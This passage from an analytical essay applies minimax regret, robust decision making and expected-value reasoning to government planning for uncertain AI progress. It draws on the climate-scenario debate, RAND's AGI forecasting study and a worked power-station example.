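The staged policy is best only if progress is gradual, but it is never more than 5 points behind the best choice. A minister who wants to minimize her largest regret would choose it without using any probabilities.

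She can also ask which probabilities would justify each policy. Let $p$ be the probability of rapid progress, and split the rest evenly between the other two futures. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{slow} = 8 - 28p, \qquad \text{fast} = 3.5 + 4.5p, \qquad \text{staged} = 7.5 - 4.5p$$

The staged policy does better than "assume slow" when the chance of rapid progress, $p$, is above about 2%, and better than "assume fast" when $p$ is below about 44%. Two advisers who put $p$ at 5% and 40% should therefore both recommend the staged policy, even though their estimates differ by a factor of eight.

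The even split between stalled and gradual progress is an assumption, and changing it shifts the range of $p$ over which the staged policy is best. If all the remaining probability goes to a stall, that range is 8% to 55%. If it all goes to gradual progress, the range is 0% to 29%. The staged policy is therefore best for any $p$ between 8% and 29%, however the remaining probability is divided.

A rough range can therefore settle the choice, but not every range will. An adviser who puts the probability of rapid progress between 20% and 80% cannot rule out "assume fast", which has the highest expected payoff when that probability is above 44%. The minister would then need better evidence or one of the decision rules for sets of credences.

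Minimising the largest regret ignores how likely each future is, so it would favour the staged policy even if rapid progress had a one-in-a-million chance. Its choice can also depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose an official suggests a crash programme with payoffs of −5, 0 and 20. Its success under rapid progress raises the regret of the other policies in that future, and the largest regrets become 40 for "assume slow", 12 for "assume fast", 17 for the staged policy and 15 for the crash programme. The rule now selects "assume fast" instead of the staged policy, although the only change is the addition of an option that the minister has rejected.

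### A future missing from the table

The table assumes that the government would notice rapid progress, but the triggers might come too late if a company made most of its advances internally, without releasing the systems or publishing test results. Suppose that when rapid progress is hidden in this way, "assume slow" scores −20, "assume fast" scores 6, and the staged policy scores −16 because the government spent money on preparations but never expanded them.

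The staged policy's largest regret rises from 5 to 22, while that of "assume fast" stays at 8, so the staged policy no longer looks safest.

The effect on expected payoffs depends on how likely hidden progress is. If the minister originally gave rapid progress a 20% probability and the other two futures 40% each, the staged policy had an expected payoff of 6.6 and "assume fast" had 4.4. If she then adds hidden progress and reduces the other three probabilities proportionally, "assume fast" becomes the better choice once hidden progress has a probability above about 9%.

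Running more simulations would not have revealed this, because a computer can only combine the assumptions that analysts give it. Once someone has thought of the problem, the minister can revise the policy, for example by requiring AI companies to report internal test results so that the triggers no longer depend on public releases. Robust decision making helps analysts find such repairs, but it does not protect against a future that nobody thinks to include.

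### The dispute over climate scenarios

Choosing which futures to include already seems to be a judgement about how probable they are. Climate researchers argued about this after 2000, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions in the twenty-first century. The scenarios came from six computer models and a wide range of assumptions, including about population and technology. The panel declined to say how likely any scenario was, because it thought this impossible.

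Stephen Schneider objected in a 2001 commentary in *Nature* that policymakers needed to know how likely serious warming was, and that if the experts did not tell them, they would estimate the probabilities themselves with less knowledge. His own estimates, described earlier, depended on his assumptions, but he thought experts were better placed than politicians to choose those assumptions.

A list of scenarios can also imply probabilities that nobody intended. Suppose a planner rates AI investment as low, medium or high, does the same for the ease of research, and assumes progress depends on the two combined. Of the nine combinations, three lead to middling progress and only one to the fastest. If she counts the combinations equally, she gives the fastest progress a one-in-nine probability without considering whether that is right. The water study's results have the same weakness, because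 the share of high-cost outcomes that a plan eliminates depends on which futures the analysts chose to simulate.

Climate research later provided an example of what worried Schneider. The high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 came without a probability, and many researchers treated it as what would happen without new climate policies. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out that the scenario required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, which had become very unlikely. They wanted scenarios to come with some indication of likelihood.

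*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) responded to the case for probabilities. It cited guidance that Schneider had written with Richard Moss on how to obtain probabilities from experts, but it addressed supporters of probabilities in general, not Schneider in particular. Nebojsa Nakicenovic, a co-author, had led the work on the 40 scenarios.

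They gave two reasons to doubt that agreed probabilities would help. Experts' estimates might be inaccurate, and a government relying on them would then spend money in the wrong places. Policymakers also tend to believe the experts whose estimates suit their existing values and priorities, so publishing a probability may not stop them from choosing a more convenient one.

The most important part of their reply distinguishes two uses of probability. "High climate sensitivity is less likely than low" is a claim about the world that may be wrong. "Policy A is better than policy B for anyone who thinks high sensitivity more likely than low" summarises a calculation, which people can accept even if they disagree about the climate. The statement that the staged policy is best for probabilities between 2% and 44% is of the second kind, so the minister must still judge whether the true probability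 falls in that range.

Lempert and colleagues illustrated this with an earlier study of climate policy by Lempert and Michael Schlesinger. The best near-term policy depended mainly on the probabilities of severe climate damage and of large swings in the climate. Lempert and Schlesinger calculated how high each probability would have to be before a government should abandon the proposed strategy. Experts could therefore concentrate on a few probabilities at the end of the analysis, rather than dozens at the beginning.

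This approach still depends on subjective judgement, and Lempert and colleagues did not claim otherwise. Analysts choose the models, the range of assumptions and the strategies to test. In some ways the method is more subjective than forecast-based analysis, because people must decide which futures they will remain vulnerable to. Lempert and colleagues advised reviewers to ask which plausible models and futures the analysts had left out.

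Schneider was right that "plausible" is a judgement about likelihood. A planner leaves out an alien invasion because she thinks it extremely unlikely. But the judgement can be much cruder than a probability for every scenario. To include rapid progress in the table, the minister only has to think it might happen. To choose the staged policy, she has to believe that the probability of rapid progress is between 2% and 44%, which is far easier to defend than a claim that it is 23%.

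Researchers on both sides came to describe climate policy as risk management but still wanted different things from experts. Schneider (2010) told a US congressional committee that the best way to help policymakers was to seek consensus on how much confidence each important conclusion deserved. Kunreuther, Heal and colleagues (2012), in *Risk Management and Climate Change*, argued that studies rarely produce agreement on how likely the outcomes are, so they recommended robust decision making.

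### RAND's advice on AGI forecasts

RAND's 2026 study of AGI forecasting applies similar ideas to AI. Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three groups:

| Group | What its members expect | Approximate dates |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Larger versions of present systems, helped by AI-assisted research, will reach AGI | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocates | Present methods are a sound basis, but AGI needs new ideas, either modest or radical | Mid-2030s to 2040s if the ideas are modest, 2050s or later if radical |
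| Economic sceptics | AI may advance quickly, but businesses and public services will take a long time to change | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

An economic sceptic can agree with a scaling maximalist that AGI will exist by 2030 and still expect most workplaces to look familiar in 2040, so these groups don't fit on a single scale. The three futures in the minister's table do not separate how fast the technology advances from how fast people adopt it. A fuller version would have separate columns for fast technology with slow adoption and fast technology with fast adoption.

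Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of looking for the most likely date. They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which military planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. They want planners to focus on plausible futures that would have serious consequences and have received too little preparation. Schneider's objection also applies here, since someone has to decide what counts as plausible.

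They also recommend different timing for different policies. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do, even before companies release them, because a system that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists. Support for research and training should continue whatever the forecasts are, since it takes years to produce results. Help for workers can wait for measurable changes in jobs and wages, provided the government has already built the means to deliver it.

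Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for governments to reconsider their plans. One is AI completing, without human help, software projects that take several weeks. The other is AI doing most of the work in more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress.

The first trigger could come soon. A three-week project takes a person about 120 hours, just under three doublings of the 16-hour task horizon that METR could measure in mid-2026. If the horizon doubles every four to seven months, AI would reach a 50% success rate on such projects between mid-2027 and early 2028. The second trigger is harder to observe because AI companies hold the best evidence.

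A trigger helps only if there is enough time to act after it. Sarma and colleagues say that the legal and administrative work needed to improve unemployment insurance and retraining takes years. If large job losses came 18 months after the first trigger, a government that had waited for the trigger would be too late. The minister should begin the slow preparations now and use triggers for measures she can introduce quickly.

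They are wary of automatic "trip wires". AI systems have already passed professional exams and tests that their designers expected to last for years, but people argued about what each result meant, and no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. This may happen again if a government waits until a trigger is reached to decide how to respond. A government that commits to a response in advance, however, may act on a misleading test score. One compromise would be for the trigger to start an urgent review automatically and for the review to decide which measures to take.

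The most important reservation Sarma and colleagues acknowledge is that, if the company heads who expect human-level AI within a few years are right, events may overtake much of the recommended preparation and leave no time to watch the evidence and adjust. They take this as a reason to begin immediately, but it is also a reason to doubt the minister's payoff of 3 for the staged policy under rapid progress. If the true payoff were −10, the staged policy would beat "assume fast" only when the probability of rapid progress was below about 18%, instead of 44%.

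The researchers found invented references and outdated facts in the language models' drafts of the study, and each of them checked every citation before publication. Some errors remain, so readers should check facts at their sources before using them:

- The study defines HLMI in one place as machines that outperform people at every task, and elsewhere as machines that do most jobs as well as a typical person. It uses the weaker definition when describing the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey, although the survey used the stronger one.
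- One chapter gives a Google system about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles. The next chapter says leading systems remain well below expert level on it, in a table of signs that governments should monitor.
- The study cites what it calls an independent European assessment, which found that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. That assessment, RAND (2025), is a joint publication of RAND and the Centre for Future Generations.

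The last error matters most, because Sarma and colleagues treat agreement between independent methods as evidence that AGI may come sooner. They acknowledge elsewhere that forecasters share social networks and incentives and so may make the same mistakes. Their advice depends much less on this evidence, since building up a government's ability to test AI systems would be sensible whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2050.

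### Preparing to be wrong

Before the current interest in AGI, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued that defence planners should plan for their predictions to fail. According to Time's *Pentagon’s Poorly-Performing Prediction Predilection*, one of his ten propositions about prediction is that the urge to predict is especially deep-rooted in the Department of Defense. The department uses predictions of future threats to choose major weapons, which can take decades to develop and then stay in service for decades more.

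In *Driving in the Dark*, Danzig (2011) urged the US Department of Defense to improve its predictions and prepare for them to fail. He recommended making decisions faster, postponing those that could wait, buying adaptable equipment, and building more of it for short service lives. He also wanted competing designs, so that one mistaken prediction would not affect everything.

These measures reduce the need for long-range forecasts. A ministry that revises its school curriculum every four years, instead of designing one to last 25, mostly needs a forecast of AI in 2030 rather than 2051. But frequent revisions take up teachers' time, and equipment that can do several jobs is often worse at each of them than equipment built for one. If the original forecast turns out to be right, the money spent on flexibility is wasted.

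Google DeepMind explicitly planned for uncertain timelines in its 2025 approach to AGI safety. Because Shah and colleagues did not assume a date for AGI, they wanted safety measures that the company could put in place quickly at any time, and concentrated on ones that fit its existing methods for training AI. This protects the company if AGI comes early, but leaves less attention for research that might take fifteen years to produce results, which could be the most valuable if AGI came in 2045.

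Shah and colleagues also assumed that AI would improve without large jumps as developers add computing power and research effort. That assumption supports using warning signs, since a system slightly below a dangerous level should appear before one above it. But they did not assume progress would be smooth over time. If AI speeds up research, the two systems could appear only months apart.

Danzig and Google DeepMind try to shorten the time between noticing a change and responding to it, while Sarma and colleagues' proposals focus more on noticing it early. The minister needs both, because an early warning is of little use if the government responds slowly, and hidden progress can still go unnoticed even when the government is able to act quickly.

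A strategy can also aim mainly to avoid the worst outcomes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and keep as many options open as possible. Their goal is neither to win a race to advanced AI nor to slow its development. A government could adopt this strategy without predicting when AGI will arrive, but it would still need some idea of which disasters were likely enough to spend money on.

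Agreement about dates would not settle every policy, either. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants had to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the US government's normal procedures. They disagreed with the others about what AGI would do, so a better forecast of when it would arrive would have made little difference.

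### Decisions that need a probability

Staged policies work when a decision-maker can start small, learn and change course. Lempert and colleagues accept that predict-then-act is probably more useful when scientists understand a problem well, or when there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once. AI in 2051 is not well understood, but some decisions about it leave few ways to hedge.

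Suppose a government could build a power station for data centres at a cost of £6 billion. The station would be worth £15 billion if demand for AI keeps growing and nothing if demand collapses. If $p$ is the probability of continued growth, the expected gain is $15p - 6$ billion pounds, so the station is worth building only if $p$ is above 40%. If the government can only narrow $p$ to between 20% and 80%, it cannot determine whether the station is worth building.

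If the government could instead pay £1 billion now for a site and permits, then decide in five years whether to build at the original price, the expected gain would be $9p - 1$. This is better than doing nothing when $p$ is above 11%, and better than building immediately when $p$ is below 83%, so it is better than both across the same range from 20% to 80%. The calculation assumes that the government will know in five years whether demand will last and that waiting costs nothing else. If either assumption is wrong, the case for waiting is weaker.

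Some decisions cannot be divided in this way. Once a company publishes an AI model's files, anyone can copy them, and the company cannot take them back. It can delay publication to run more tests, but eventually it has to weigh the benefits against the chance of serious misuse. A government faces the same problem when it must accept or reject a treaty that has no provision for leaving.

Setting a budget also requires a judgement about likelihood, even when the policy is robust. A minister who knows that testing AI systems is worthwhile in every future still has to decide whether to spend £50 million or £5 billion on it. Sarma and colleagues describe the common argument that governments should prepare for early AGI because too little preparation would be worse than too much. They warn that this argument can justify almost any amount of spending, since every additional safety measure looks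 worthwhile compared with a catastrophe. The harms of too much preparation are harder to see, and include small companies that cannot afford to comply with the rules and useful research that nobody does.

Rules that avoid probabilities can contradict each other, so they do not solve the problem. If the government has to build the power station now or never, choosing the option with the least bad worst case means not building, since building could lose £6 billion. Minimising the largest regret means building, because wrongly deciding not to build would forgo a gain of £9 billion. To choose between the rules, the minister would have to decide how much weight to give each mistake, and it is hard to see how she could do that sensibly without asking whether the probability of growing demand is above or below 40%.
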